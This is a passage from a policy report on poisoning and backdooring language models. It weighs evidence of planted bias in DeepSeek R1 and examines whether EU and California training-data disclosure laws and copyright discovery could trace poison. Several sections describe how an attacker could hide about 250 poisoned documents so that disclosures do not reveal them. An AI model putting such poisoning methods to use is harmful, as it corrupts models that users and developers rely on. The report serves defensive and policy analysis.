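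In a follow-up, the researchers asked R1 for a complete website for a Uyghur community group, and it produced a working site whose administration page was open to anyone. They repeated the request several times and found severe flaws every time, while a website for a football fan club had milder ones. The experiment combined several sensitive subjects in one prompt, so it does not show which ones affected the results.

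### Why a positive result does not show planting

CrowdStrike did not conclude that anyone had planted a backdoor, and it thought DeepSeek was unlikely to have trained R1 to write insecure code. VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs* went further and described the company as "weaponizing" its compliance with Chinese law. The test cannot support that claim, because at least three ordinary causes could produce similar results.

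The first is policy. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity, so a developer has a legal reason to train its models on the official line. China Media Project's *China's Global AI Firewall* (2025) cites data from the non-profit SpeechMap.ai showing that R1-0528, an update of R1, was the most tightly controlled DeepSeek model up to then. It often answered sensitive questions with standard government phrasing. Such a change between versions is more likely to come from the developer's own training than from a stranger's web pages. Whether it counts as a secret loyalty is debatable, since the rules that call for it are public.

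Ordinary training data is another possible cause. Chinese-language text contains a great deal of state media, so a model might learn the official view by learning Chinese. This would explain why Kimi K2 Thinking agreed with far more talking points in Chinese than in English. But a developer that trained its model to follow Chinese rules might do most of that training in Chinese, which would produce the same difference. In *Analysis of LLM Bias (Chinese Propaganda & Anti-US Sentiment) in DeepSeek-R1*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2025) asked R1 and an OpenAI model 1,200 questions in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. This design can separate the effect of the language from that of the model, but it cannot show whether anybody intended the bias.

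Training can also have side effects. CrowdStrike's preferred explanation is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour changes how it behaves elsewhere. If political training taught R1 to treat the Falun Gong as bad, it might do worse work whenever the name appears. CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment* found a comparable effect in answers about politically sensitive topics in other countries. Kimi switched to Chinese party messaging in about a third of its answers and DeepSeek in about a quarter, whatever the country's relations with China. Some answers left out the country in the question, which someone planting propaganda would have little reason to want.

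The details of CrowdStrike's results also fit a side effect better than sabotage. Some of the code would not run, and a refusal is obvious to the customer, whereas a saboteur would want working code with a flaw nobody notices. But a saboteur might choose a weak effect because it is harder to detect, so the small size of the increase does not favor either explanation.

Bayes' rule gives a way to weigh such evidence:

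odds of planting after the test = odds before × P(result | planted) / P(result | not planted)

Suppose a tester thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that somebody secretly planted a pro-government slant in a model. A narrative test would come out positive for 90 per cent of models with a planted slant, but also for 60 per cent of models without one, because policy, data or side effects can produce the same result. A positive result would then multiply the odds of a planted slant by 1.5, which raises the probability from 10 to only about 14 per cent. These numbers are invented, but any test that reacts to several common causes will have the same weakness.

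Evidence from outside the model would help more, such as poisoned documents in the corpus, records of who added them, or a clean version of the model for comparison. Testers of DeepSeek have none of these. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* notes that the company's account of its data does not distinguish the data it crawled from the data it took from existing collections. DeepSeek has said that some web pages in its data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even its staff may not know where every trait of the model came from.

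Comparing related models is of limited help. CrowdStrike also tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers, and this model often showed the same faults more strongly. But *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a DeepSeek model that claimed there was no evidence of the detention of Uyghurs, and a model distilled from it that acknowledged the detention. A trait may or may not pass to the next model, and neither result shows how the first model acquired it.

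### Whether testing should be compulsory

Much of the argument for official testing concerns foreign models. A commentary in Just Security, an online law and policy journal, argues that running a Chinese model locally does not remove its political slant. It warns that as companies build such models into search engines and office software, Beijing's account of history could become the default for people who never chose it. It cites Estonia's foreign intelligence service, which found that R1 distorted facts about the Baltic states. The commentary also says CAISI has found that the slant deepens with every new Chinese model. However, CAISI described Kimi K2 Thinking as relatively uncensored in English and reported no scores for the three models it assessed in 2026.

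This argument justifies testing for harmful behaviour, whatever its cause. A Tibetan bank that receives insecure code has the same problem whether or not somebody planted the fault. CrowdStrike advises companies to test an AI assistant in the setting where they will use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. Companies can do this, but they won't know which subjects to test unless somebody has already found the ones that trigger the harmful behaviour.

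One objection is cost, which the European Commission accepts in part: under the Code, scrutiny should be proportionate to the risk, and small companies can comply in simpler ways. The US government objects more broadly to foreign rules, and NIST has tasked its testing centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".

The cost of running the prompts is probably not the main difficulty for the largest developers. Suppose a tester wanted to check 1,000 subjects for a rise in vulnerable code like the one CrowdStrike found for Tibet. The tester would need about 1,260 answers per subject, or 1.26 million in all, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting each real effect and a 5 per cent chance of any false alarm across the list. That is about 42 times as many answers as CrowdStrike collected from each model, but software can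 generate and grade them. The test would still cover only one kind of harm and only the subjects on the list.

A more serious objection to a compulsory test is that there are no accepted methods for it. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al.) finds shortcomings in Articles 15 and 55, and is meant to inform the standards and measurement methods that the Act still needs. The Act tells the European Commission to encourage such methods. Until they exist, two developers could run very different tests and both claim to have complied.

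Buyers may also wrongly treat a passed test as proof that a model is clean. Hershkovitz gives the example of a poisoned model that received full certification. A pass can be weak evidence. If 1 per cent of models were poisoned and a test caught 5 per cent of those with no false alarms, then by Bayes' rule a model that passed would still have a 0.95 per cent chance of being poisoned. If the test caught half, the chance would fall to 0.5 per cent. Lamerton and Roger's black-box tests caught nothing at the levels of knowledge that a real auditor might have.

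A duty to examine the training data and report the method would be easier to defend than a pass mark. The developer would have to disclose what it searched for, how much of the corpus it searched and what access outsiders had. A buyer could then see when a model had passed a test for cyberattacks but nobody had looked for a backdoor. The Code already requires signatories to describe to the EU's AI Office their evaluations and the access that outside evaluators received. Adding the search for tampering, whether by an employee or through the open web, to that description would require only a small change to the rules, but developers would have more work to do.

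## Laws that make developers describe their training data

Two laws require developers to publish some information about their training data. The relevant part of the EU AI Act has applied to developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's AB 2013 has applied to developers of generative AI since January 2026. Legislators wrote these laws to address copyright, privacy and consumer choice, not poisoning. An honest developer's disclosure under either law would be almost the same whether or not its corpus contained a few hundred planted documents. The disclosures are more useful to someone who has already found a poisoned page and wants to know which models could have trained on it.

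### What the European summary contains

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of the content used to train a model. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. The summary covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning, and developers of free, open models have to publish one too. It does not have to cover material that a chatbot only looks up while answering, so it could leave out the Pravda articles that chatbots found by searching the web.

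The developer must name and link to each "large" public dataset, but need only describe the rest in general terms. A dataset is large if it makes up more than 3 per cent of all the public data of the same type, such as text or images, that the developer used. If a model trained on 260 billion tokens of public text, the developer could leave a dataset of up to 7.8 billion tokens unnamed. That is more than 18,000 times as much text as the 250 poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

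The rules for websites depend on who crawled them. A developer that runs its own crawler must name the crawler, give the months in which it collected pages, and list the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content collected. Small and medium-sized companies must list the top 5 per cent or 1,000 domains, whichever is lower. But the template counts Common Crawl as a public dataset, so a developer that takes its web pages from there only has to name the archive, and its summary might not mention any websites.

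The template requires less detail about private data. A developer must state whether it has licensed data from rights holders and what type of data it licensed, but it doesn't have to name the rights holders. The Commission reasons that rights holders already know about the deals they have signed. The developer must name a dataset from another private supplier only if the dataset is publicly known. It must also state whether it trained on users' conversations with its models or on user data from its other services, and describe those services.

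For synthetic data, the developer names any model on the market whose output it trained on and describes any other model it used. This covers models that give feedback during training, but not models that only clean or enrich existing data. It is unclear whether it covers a model that rewrites web pages in better prose, although experiments have shown that paraphrases can pass on the rewriting model's preferences. The last part of the form covers how the developer respects copyright opt-outs and removes illegal content, which is unlikely to include praise for Tarrow, the imaginary helmet maker.

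The Commission intends the summary to help copyright holders enforce their rights, support data protection, let companies that build on a model judge how diverse its data is, assist researchers, and make markets more competitive. The research purpose is the most relevant to security, because the Commission hopes that academics will assess "the potential risks and harms associated with the data used". They would have to do so without a list of the individual documents, because the Commission decided that such a list would go beyond a summary and that developers' trade secrets needed protection.

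### OpenAI's summaries and the AI Office

OpenAI's summaries for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.2 are dated 29 and 30 July 2026, a few days before the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rule on 2 August. The Commission wants each summary published no later than the model. OpenAI published its safety report on GPT-5.5 in April. If the model was on sale in the EU by then and the July summary was the first version, the summary was about three months late.

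OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated 2 September, states that Astra, the company's current flagship, is "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) state the same about those models. This entry could help trace poison, because anyone who found a backdoor in an open model could search for every summary that named that model as a starting point. Astra's entry rules out inheritance through an earlier model's weights, but Astra could still have picked up a trait from text that an earlier model wrote.

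OpenAI says that the information on types and quantities of data applies to Astra and "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle". The Commission requires developers to update a summary when further training makes it out of date, every six months or sooner if the change is significant. A later round of fine-tuning could include 90 poisoned examples, roughly the number used to plant a simple backdoor in GPT-3.5 Turbo, without changing the types of data or the approximate quantity. OpenAI could therefore leave the summary unchanged and still comply.

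The AI Office can check whether a developer has completed the template correctly, ask for corrections, and fine the developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. However, according to the Commission's notice, the AI Office will not check whether a developer used specific content, so a complaint that a summary left out a poisoned page would be unlikely to lead to a search of the corpus. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the EU market before August 2025.

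Developers must also give the AI Office fuller documentation on request, which stays confidential. Annex XI of the Act lists its contents, which include where the data came from, how the developer selected and cleaned it, the number of data points, and any measures for detecting unsuitable sources. The last item is more relevant to poisoning than anything in the public summary, since a developer that had searched its corpus for planted text could describe the search there. But a developer could also answer by describing a spam filter. Developers of free, open models don't have to supply this documentation unless their models pose a systemic risk.

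### What California requires

AB 2013 requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets behind a generative AI system, posted on the developer's website. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, goes through its 12 topics. The developer must describe:

- the sources or owners of the datasets, and whether it bought or licensed them
- the purpose and type of the data, and the number of data points, for which a range is enough
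- whether the data includes copyrighted material, personal information or aggregate information about consumers
- whether the developer cleaned or processed the data, and why
- when it collected the data and first used it, and whether it is still collecting
- whether it used synthetic data.

California's law goes further than the European rule in some respects. It covers systems released since January 2022 and applies to companies of any size. According to Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, which reproduces the text, "train" includes testing, validating and fine-tuning. Goodwin's *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide, warns that the law may cover companies that materially modify someone else's model. A company that fine-tuned an open model on exercises published by Tarrow might therefore have to disclose the source of the exercises.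 With only a few datasets to describe, the company could easily name the publisher, but Tarrow could have published the exercises under another name.

AB 2013 exempts systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely to operate aircraft, and systems developed for national security or defence that only a federal body can use, as quoted in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*. Banerjee and Aarne consider states the most likely attackers, and government systems would be attractive targets for them. AB 2013 does not help with poisoning in these exempt systems, although the public would have little use for a summary of a secret military corpus.

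The first disclosures were very general. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists public data, data from partners, information from users and human trainers, and synthetic data, amounting to "trillions of tokens". Popular AI notes that this one document covers OpenAI's systems together and dates the start of data collection to around 2018. Such a long period is almost useless for an investigation because it doesn't show whether a page planted in 2025 appeared too late to be in a particular model's training data. The European form is more useful here because it requires the latest month of data collection for each model.

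Anthropic's disclosure was similarly broad, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). The law firm Ervin Cohen & Jessup notes that an earlier version of the bill required a "description of each dataset". Legislators replaced this with the high-level summary, partly because a developer's choice of datasets might be a trade secret. The firm doubts that one summary covering all the datasets meets the law's purpose. If a developer can satisfy the first topic with a bare list of sources, readers won't learn which company supplied which dataset.

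### xAI's challenge

Elon Musk's company xAI, now called SpaceXAI, sued California on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes xAI's complaint, in which the company calls the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law is unconstitutional because it violates the First Amendment by compelling the company to speak, takes its trade secrets without compensation, and is too vague to follow.

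The argument about speech depends on how strictly the courts examine the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, which would require California to show that it has a compelling reason for the law and that the law closely fits that reason. California argues that the summaries are factual statements about a product, which states can require much more easily. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supports the state and compares the summary to an ingredient label. It also points out that xAI has already published its summary without evident harm to its business.

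Comparing AB 2013 to a food label is a good argument that the law is ordinary, but it also shows why the law would not expose poisoning. A bread label lists flour whether or not one sack was contaminated. To find the affected loaves, a bakery needs batch numbers and delivery records, and AB 2013 requires nothing like them for training data.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law on 4 March 2026. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech, applied an intermediate standard, and found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. He criticised the company for relying on "generalizations and hypotheticals" (quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law*, 2026). Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* notes that he did not rule the law constitutional, only that xAI had not met the demanding standard for emergency relief.

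The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard xAI's appeal on 18 November. Atkins (2026) reports in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* that the judges appeared sceptical of xAI and cited recent decisions that upheld disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. One judge, Danielle Forrest, also asked California's lawyers where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI, and the law remains in force meanwhile.

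California's defence relies on the law requiring only a high-level description, which its lawyers argue does not reveal any specific trade secret. If the state demanded lists of files or suppliers, which would be far more useful for tracing poison, xAI's trade-secret argument would be stronger. A victory for California would therefore keep the present summaries in place but would not show that a state could require more.

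A broad victory for xAI could affect more than training-data laws. The company wants courts to apply the lenient test for factual disclosures only to rules against misleading advertising, or only to speech that proposes a sale. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, warns that such a ruling would call into question other AI transparency laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. A future state law requiring developers to report how they had searched for poisoning would face the same objection.

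Some supporters of AB 2013 expect too much of it. *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, by CAIDP, a non-profit that campaigns for AI accountability, argues that removing certain training data is probably the best safeguard against misuse of AI for weapons of mass destruction, and that without transparency nobody can tell whether a developer has done it. The law's item on cleaning is relevant, but a developer could write that it removed harmful content and give no details. It could write the same about poisoned data, and readers could not check either claim.

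### How 250 poisoned documents would appear

Suppose an attacker plants one document on each of 250 small websites. A developer's own crawler collects them along with 260 million other documents from a million domains, and all 250 pass the filters. The developer does not notice them and completes both forms honestly.

| Entry | Law | Difference from a clean corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | EU | None, because the whole range from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens is a single band |
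| Named public datasets | EU | None |
| Largest 10 per cent of domains | EU | Usually none |
| Period of collection | Both | None |
| Sources or owners | California | None |
| Number of data points | California | 260,000,250 instead of 260,000,000, if the developer gives an exact count |
| Cleaning and its purpose | California | None |

If the attacker had registered all 250 sites for the purpose, there would be 1,000,250 domains, and a list of the largest 10 per cent would have about 25 more names. These would be innocent sites from just below the old cut-off, because the attacker's sites, with a single page each, would be at the bottom of the ranking. If the attacker had used comments on existing sites, the number of domains would stay the same. One planted text might lift a borderline site onto the list, but a reader would need the list for the clean corpus to notice.

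Small sites also go unlisted because the template calls for names in the form "example.com", so a hosting service with millions of blogs takes up one line. The attacker could place all 250 documents on separate blogs at one such service, and a reader would see only the service's name.

These entries are about equally likely whether the corpus is poisoned or clean, so they should not change how much a reader suspects poisoning.

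The forms are more useful when poison is concentrated on one site. DFRLab found about 40,000 pages from the Pravda network's English-language site in Common Crawl. If a developer crawled a site of that size directly, it would probably rank among the largest 10 per cent of domains, and anyone could then look for its name in the summary. Finding the name would show that the developer had used some of the site's content, but not how much or whether it affected the model.

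The dates and crawler names could also help an investigator who already had a lead. Suppose the owner of a cycling forum discovers that somebody planted comments about Tarrow in March 2026. Any model whose developer stopped collecting data in December 2025 cannot have trained on them. For later models, the owner could search the forum's server logs for the crawlers that developers name in their summaries. A crawler that visited after March probably fetched the comments, although a filter might have removed them later.

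The Commission also recommends that developers disclose, when someone with a legitimate interest asks, whether they scraped content from a domain missing from the public list. An investigator who knew which sites to ask about could use such requests to check all 250 small sites. But the recommendation is voluntary, and it concerns protected works such as copyrighted articles. A developer could refuse to answer a security researcher who did not own any of the sites.

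### Bought data and data from a poisoned model

If a developer bought a poisoned dataset from a broker, its European summary would record that it had private data from a third party, describe the content in general terms, and name the dataset only if it was publicly known. The entry would be the same whether or not the data was poisoned. If somebody later exposed the broker, the public could not use the summaries to find out which models had been trained on its data.

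AB 2013 could do better, because it requires developers to disclose the "sources or owners" of their datasets. How strictly developers read that phrase matters more for tracing poison than anything else in the law. On a strict reading, the developer would name the broker, and one search of the published summaries would list the broker's customers. As developers have read it so far, the entry would mention only data from third parties.

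Data labelled by people is even harder to trace. The European template puts it under other sources, which require only a short narrative description. The developer would not have to name a labelling contractor even if an attacker had infiltrated it, as Souly and colleagues suggest could happen.

The European form is more useful than a disclosure under AB 2013 when a poisoned model has generated training data. The developer must name the model that generated the data if it is on the market, and link to that model's own summary where one exists. If researchers then found a backdoor in the named model, they would know which other models to test. AB 2013 only requires the developer to state that it used synthetic data, so researchers could not identify those models from the disclosures.

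The chain of links can be incomplete, however. OpenAI does not have to publish a summary for GPT-4.1, which passed on a preference for owls through lists of numbers, until August 2027, because it released the model in April 2025. Even a complete chain would give only the model's name, because the template has no entry for its system prompt. A developer that used a private model has to describe that model's training data only if it knows what the data was, and only as far as other people need the description to exercise their rights.

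Neither form would help if the developer itself were the attacker. The Commission expects companies to report in good faith, and a company that wanted to give its chatbot a secret loyalty could hide the relevant examples among its human-written training data. A general description of that data would still be accurate, so the company would not have to lie.

### Records of individual files

Tracing 250 documents requires a record for each document, not for each dataset. Several existing provenance standards partly meet this need. The Data & Trust Alliance, a group of large companies, has published standards for describing a dataset's source, history and permitted uses. A buyer could use them to learn who issued a dataset and how its contents were collected. But the label describes the dataset as a whole, so adding 250 documents without the issuer's knowledge would not change it.

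An AI bill of materials lists what went into a system, including its datasets, base model and software. The idea comes from software security, where companies use such lists to quickly check whether they use a component with a newly discovered flaw. The formats SPDX and CycloneDX both have entries for datasets. If a dataset turned out to be poisoned, a company with good bills of materials could find every model it had trained on that dataset. Whether it could also find the poisoned file would depend on how finely it had divided the data, since a single entry can cover one file or all of Common Crawl.

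A publisher can add protection against later changes to a dataset by signing its list of file hashes. The signature doesn't expose poison that was in the data before signing, but if the seller planted it, the signature makes it hard for the seller to deny having supplied the file.

A full record would need little storage. An address, a time and a hash take up perhaps 150 bytes per document, so a record of 260 million documents would need about 39 gigabytes, some 4 per cent of the size of the text. At 1,000 tokens per document, a record of the 100-trillion-token corpus that Banerjee and Aarne imagine would need about 15 terabytes, which fits on a few hard drives. The bigger obstacle is keeping the record accurate while software filters, merges and rewrites the documents.

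Such a record would let an investigator look up a known page, and it could occasionally provide the first clue to an attack. For example, if 250 of the addresses belonged to sites registered in the same week, an investigator could find them by checking registration dates. Poisoned comments on long-established sites would not show this pattern, so an investigator would have to find them by their content.

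Developers would probably refuse to publish such a record, but they could commit themselves to one without revealing it. Cryptographers use a structure called a Merkle tree for this purpose. Let h₁ to h₄ be the hashes of four documents, and let H be the function that turns its inputs into a new hash. The developer combines the hashes in pairs until one is left:

root = H(H(h₁, h₂), H(h₃, h₄))

The developer publishes only the root, which reveals nothing useful about the documents. Suppose a regulator later asks whether the third document was in the corpus. The developer supplies h₄ and H(h₁, h₂). The regulator hashes the document to get h₃, combines it with the other two values, and checks that the result matches the published root. For N documents, the developer has to supply about log₂ N values. For 260 million documents, that is 28 values, or less than a kilobyte.

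If the developer had sorted the hashes first, it could also prove that a document was absent by revealing the two neighbouring hashes it would fall between. The developer could not delete a document from the record undetected after publishing the root. But it could have left the document out from the start, and the method does not prove that the developer trained the model on the data in the tree. Cleaning a page also changes its hash, so the developer would have to record each page both as collected and as used in training.

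### Whether openness helps attackers

Information about training data can also help people poison it. Graf and colleagues point out that open projects such as Olmo, DCLM and FineWeb publish their exact sources and processing tools, which an attacker could use to choose targets and get past the filters. They think the danger may be greater in languages with less text online, where the same effort would produce a larger share of the corpus. But they add that nobody has yet analysed how much an attacker would gain.

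Their measurements give a rough upper limit on how much predicting which comments survive could help an attacker. With perfect prediction, an attacker would need to post only 250 comments, instead of about 6,500, to get 250 into the corpus. In practice the reduction would be smaller, because pages and filters change and moderators delete comments. It would also come mostly from knowing the filters, which neither the EU nor California requires developers to publish.

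A list of sources gives an attacker much less. Most attackers would guess that a developer uses Common Crawl. The European list of large domains might show which forums a developer's own crawler visits, and xAI has similarly argued that even a partial account of its sources could show competitors what to collect. The developer publishes the list after collecting the data, so it comes too late to help anyone poison that model. It could help an attacker poison the next model if the developer uses the same sites again.

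Investigators gain most when they can examine the data itself. The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology cites a 2023 study by the Stanford Internet Observatory that found child sexual abuse material in several prominent training datasets. Tech Policy Press' *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* argues that the public learns of such problems only when outside researchers can look inside a dataset. Research on poisoning also depends on public access. Graf and colleagues needed the public filters behind Dolma 3 to measure how many comments survive filtering, and DFRLab could count Pravda pages because anyone can search Common Crawl. The kind of summary required in Europe or California would not have been enough for any of these studies.

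A developer could instead let approved investigators search its corpus without publishing the corpus or the filters. Investigators would gain far more from this than attackers would. An attacker who gained access to the search could check whether a planted page was in the corpus, but attackers already know what to look for and can usually test the finished model.

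## Copyright disputes and access to training data

Copyright owners have already searched OpenAI's training data on terms much like these. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023, alleging that they had copied millions of its articles to train the models behind ChatGPT. Other publishers and several authors brought similar cases. In a US lawsuit, each side must share relevant evidence with the other before trial, in a process called discovery, and in these cases the evidence included the training data.

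### Inside the inspection room

The authors reached an agreement first. According to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024), the authors' representatives could inspect the data on a computer with no internet connection at OpenAI's San Francisco office. They had to show identification and sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement. They could take notes but not copy training data into them. Futurism reported that OpenAI had never before let an outside party see the data.

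The newspapers began their own inspection in October 2024, and about three weeks later they and OpenAI described it in a letter to the judge. The publishers, who file jointly as the News Plaintiffs, had spent 27 person-days searching and had found millions of their works. They complained of nearly a dozen disruptions in the first week and said OpenAI had refused to install some of their software. OpenAI replied that it had organised hundreds of terabytes of text for them, built a powerful virtual machine (a simulated computer running on a server) to search it, and installed hundreds of tools. It blamed the disruptions on badly formed searches and pointed out that the data had been available since June.

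Later that November, OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results from one of two virtual machines. *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* (Yadav, 2024) calls the erasure an accident and reports that the publishers had to redo weeks of work.

The two sides also disagreed about who should search the data. The publishers wanted OpenAI to state which of their works it had used for each model from GPT-1 to GPT-4o. OpenAI answered that the publishers had listed nearly 20 million works, which amounted to almost 500 million separate requests. It also told the court that it had no tools for searching the data efficiently.

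In a July 2026 motion for sanctions, the News Plaintiffs (2026) accused OpenAI of misleading the court about this. They say a company witness, questioned for a second time that April, revealed that OpenAI had been searching for their content since before the first of them sued. This is one side's account, and much of the testimony is redacted in the public copy. OpenAI had earlier said that the search tool the publishers identified did not do what they were asking for. The dispute bears on poisoning because a developer that can quickly search its corpus for a known text could, with little effort, tell an investigator whether it trained on a particular page.

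### What the rules allow

The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's public *Stipulation and Order re: Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025) sets out the detailed rules for Microsoft's part of the data. The rules cover only data used to post-train OpenAI's models. The table compares how the rules would affect a publisher looking for its own articles and an investigator looking for unknown poison.

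| Rule | Search for known articles | Search for unknown poison |
|---|---|---|
| Inspectors name each visitor five business days ahead | A small inconvenience | A delay whenever a find calls for a new specialist |
| Inspectors can run their own software if Microsoft approves it, day and night if necessary | Text-matching software is enough | A language model that rates documents would need far more computing power |
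| Notes can include hit counts and match scores, but no training data | The counts are evidence in themselves | Nobody could take the suspicious documents away to train a test model |
| Inspectors can request limited extracts, and Microsoft has seven business days to respond | Enough for examples | Enough to show a few poisoned documents |
| Only lawyers, experts and others whom the court's orders authorise can see the data | The publisher can still make its case in court | The investigator could not warn other developers |

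Developers may also object to particular inspectors. OpenAI tried to keep confidential files from the newspapers' expert, Ricardo Baeza-Yates, because he worked for another AI company. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails to Block AI Researcher From Seeing Files in NYT Row* (2025) reports that the judge let him see the files because OpenAI had not shown that his employer was a "meaningful competitor". Developers would probably raise this objection more often in a search for poisoning, because many of the people best qualified to conduct one work for rival laboratories.

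### Known text and unknown text

The publishers could give OpenAI the full text and web address of every article in dispute, so the articles could be found by matching text. An investigator of poisoning usually has no text to match, and would almost certainly find none of 250 poisoned documents in a large corpus by reading at random for 27 person-days.

The room would be much more useful to an investigator with a lead. Somebody who suspected Tarrow, the imaginary helmet maker, could search for its name and look for the same praise on unrelated websites. A publisher can show copying by finding its article in the corpus, but the investigator would also have to show that the documents changed the model. As with the Pravda pages, that would require a second model trained without the suspect documents, and only the developer is likely to have the data and computing power to train it.

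The publishers also obtained records of what ChatGPT wrote. In January 2026, a judge rejected OpenAI's privacy objections and upheld an order for it to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026). PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expert found 24 verbatim copies of articles in those conversations. The News Plaintiffs argue that the sample is unreliable because OpenAI deleted billions of conversations and replaced a tenth of the ones the plaintiffs had selected. In March 2026, the court ordered OpenAI to hand over another 88 million logs from before it introduced a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

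Such logs could greatly help in finding belief manipulation, because they contain real users' questions, which a tester would otherwise have to guess. If one conversation in 100,000 were about helmets, a sample of 20 million would contain about 200 of them. The sample would be less reliable for finding a backdoor. If the developer held 40 billion conversations and 1,000 of them included the phrase on Tarrow's vouchers, the sample would have a 61 per cent chance of containing none of the 1,000.

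### Where the two main cases stand

On 4 September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. The main issue is fair use, the US rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges consider, among other things, whether the new use transforms the original and whether it harms the original's market.

According to PPC Land, the publishers say OpenAI took 10.8 million articles. They also say its products compete with the journalism they were built on. Digiday's *Paywall violation 'eviscerates' fair use defense* quotes an internal message in which the head of ChatGPT called OpenAI's products "largely substitutive". It also quotes the founder of a publishers' licensing group, who argues that the companies' deals with other publishers prove the articles have a market price. OpenAI argues that training transforms the articles and that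 its models very rarely reproduce them. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Backs OpenAI In New York Times' Copyright Case* (2026) reports that the US Justice Department supports the company and told the court that the public benefits "far outweigh any competitive harm". The Times replied that AI and creators can both thrive if AI companies pay for what they use.

The Wikimedia Foundation took a middle position, telling the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not. The ruling was still pending on 2 November, according to Rijo (2026) in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*.

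In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled in Bartz v. Anthropic, a class action by book authors, that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping pirated copies was not. The Indian Express' *US judge approves Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement of copyright lawsuit* reports that Anthropic had saved more than 7 million pirated books in a "central library", not all of them necessarily for training. The company also bought and scanned millions of printed books, which the judge allowed. His successor approved a $1.5 billion settlement in July 2026. It covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, according to the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026). Some authors opted out and are still suing.

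The case revealed facts that disclosures under the EU template or California's AB 2013 might not have, including the names of the pirate libraries. These facts are useful for tracing poison, since a copy from a pirate library might differ from the publisher's edition and a scan of a printed book is much harder to tamper with. But the case was about where the files came from, so nobody needed to check whether the text was genuine.

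Anthropic must now destroy the pirated files the agreement covers, as Thubron reports in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*. The authors have good reason to want this, but if someone later suspected that one of the books had been altered, the file would no longer be there to check. A developer could reduce this problem by keeping a hash of each file, which would identify the book without preserving a copy.

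Neither case gives future investigators a reliable way to inspect training data. Publishers could inspect OpenAI's data because the use of their articles was in dispute. If courts settle that training on lawfully acquired text is fair use, later plaintiffs may have to focus on how the developer acquired the text, and judges may see less reason to order access to the full training data.

### A subpoena for training records

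The TRAIN Act, a bill before the US Congress, would let copyright owners ask for training records without first suing. Senator Peter Welch proposed it in 2024 and again in July 2025, and two members of the House introduced their own version in January 2026. The Office of Senator Peter Welch (2024) says the procedure follows one that copyright owners already use against internet piracy.

According to Mondaq, the House version of the bill would let a copyright owner who believes in good faith that a developer trained a model on its work request a subpoena from the clerk of a federal district court. The developer would have to supply copies of the training material, or records "sufficient to identify them with certainty". The bill also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model.

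Rights holders could find out whether they had a case before paying to pursue it. Developers could fairly object to the burden, since the request for 20 million works came from a single group of publishers, and a clerk, unlike a judge, would presumably not weigh the cost of a search.

The bill would do little to help someone investigating poisoning, because investigators seldom own the poisoned text. The owner of a cycling forum could use it to ask about the forum's own articles. If the developer supplied copies, they might include the comments that Tarrow had planted under the articles, but a record that only identified the articles would not. Tarrow would own the copyright in its comments if they were long and original enough. It could believe in good faith that a developer had trained on them, and through the subpoena it would learn which of them were in the training data.

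### What a search for poisoning would need instead

A rule written for poisoning would have to require more detail than a copyright case does. Investigators would need to search the training data by subject and source as well as by exact wording. They would also need to know when the developer collected each document and at which stage of training it was used. The developer would have to compare models trained with and without the suspicious documents, or let investigators do so on its premises.

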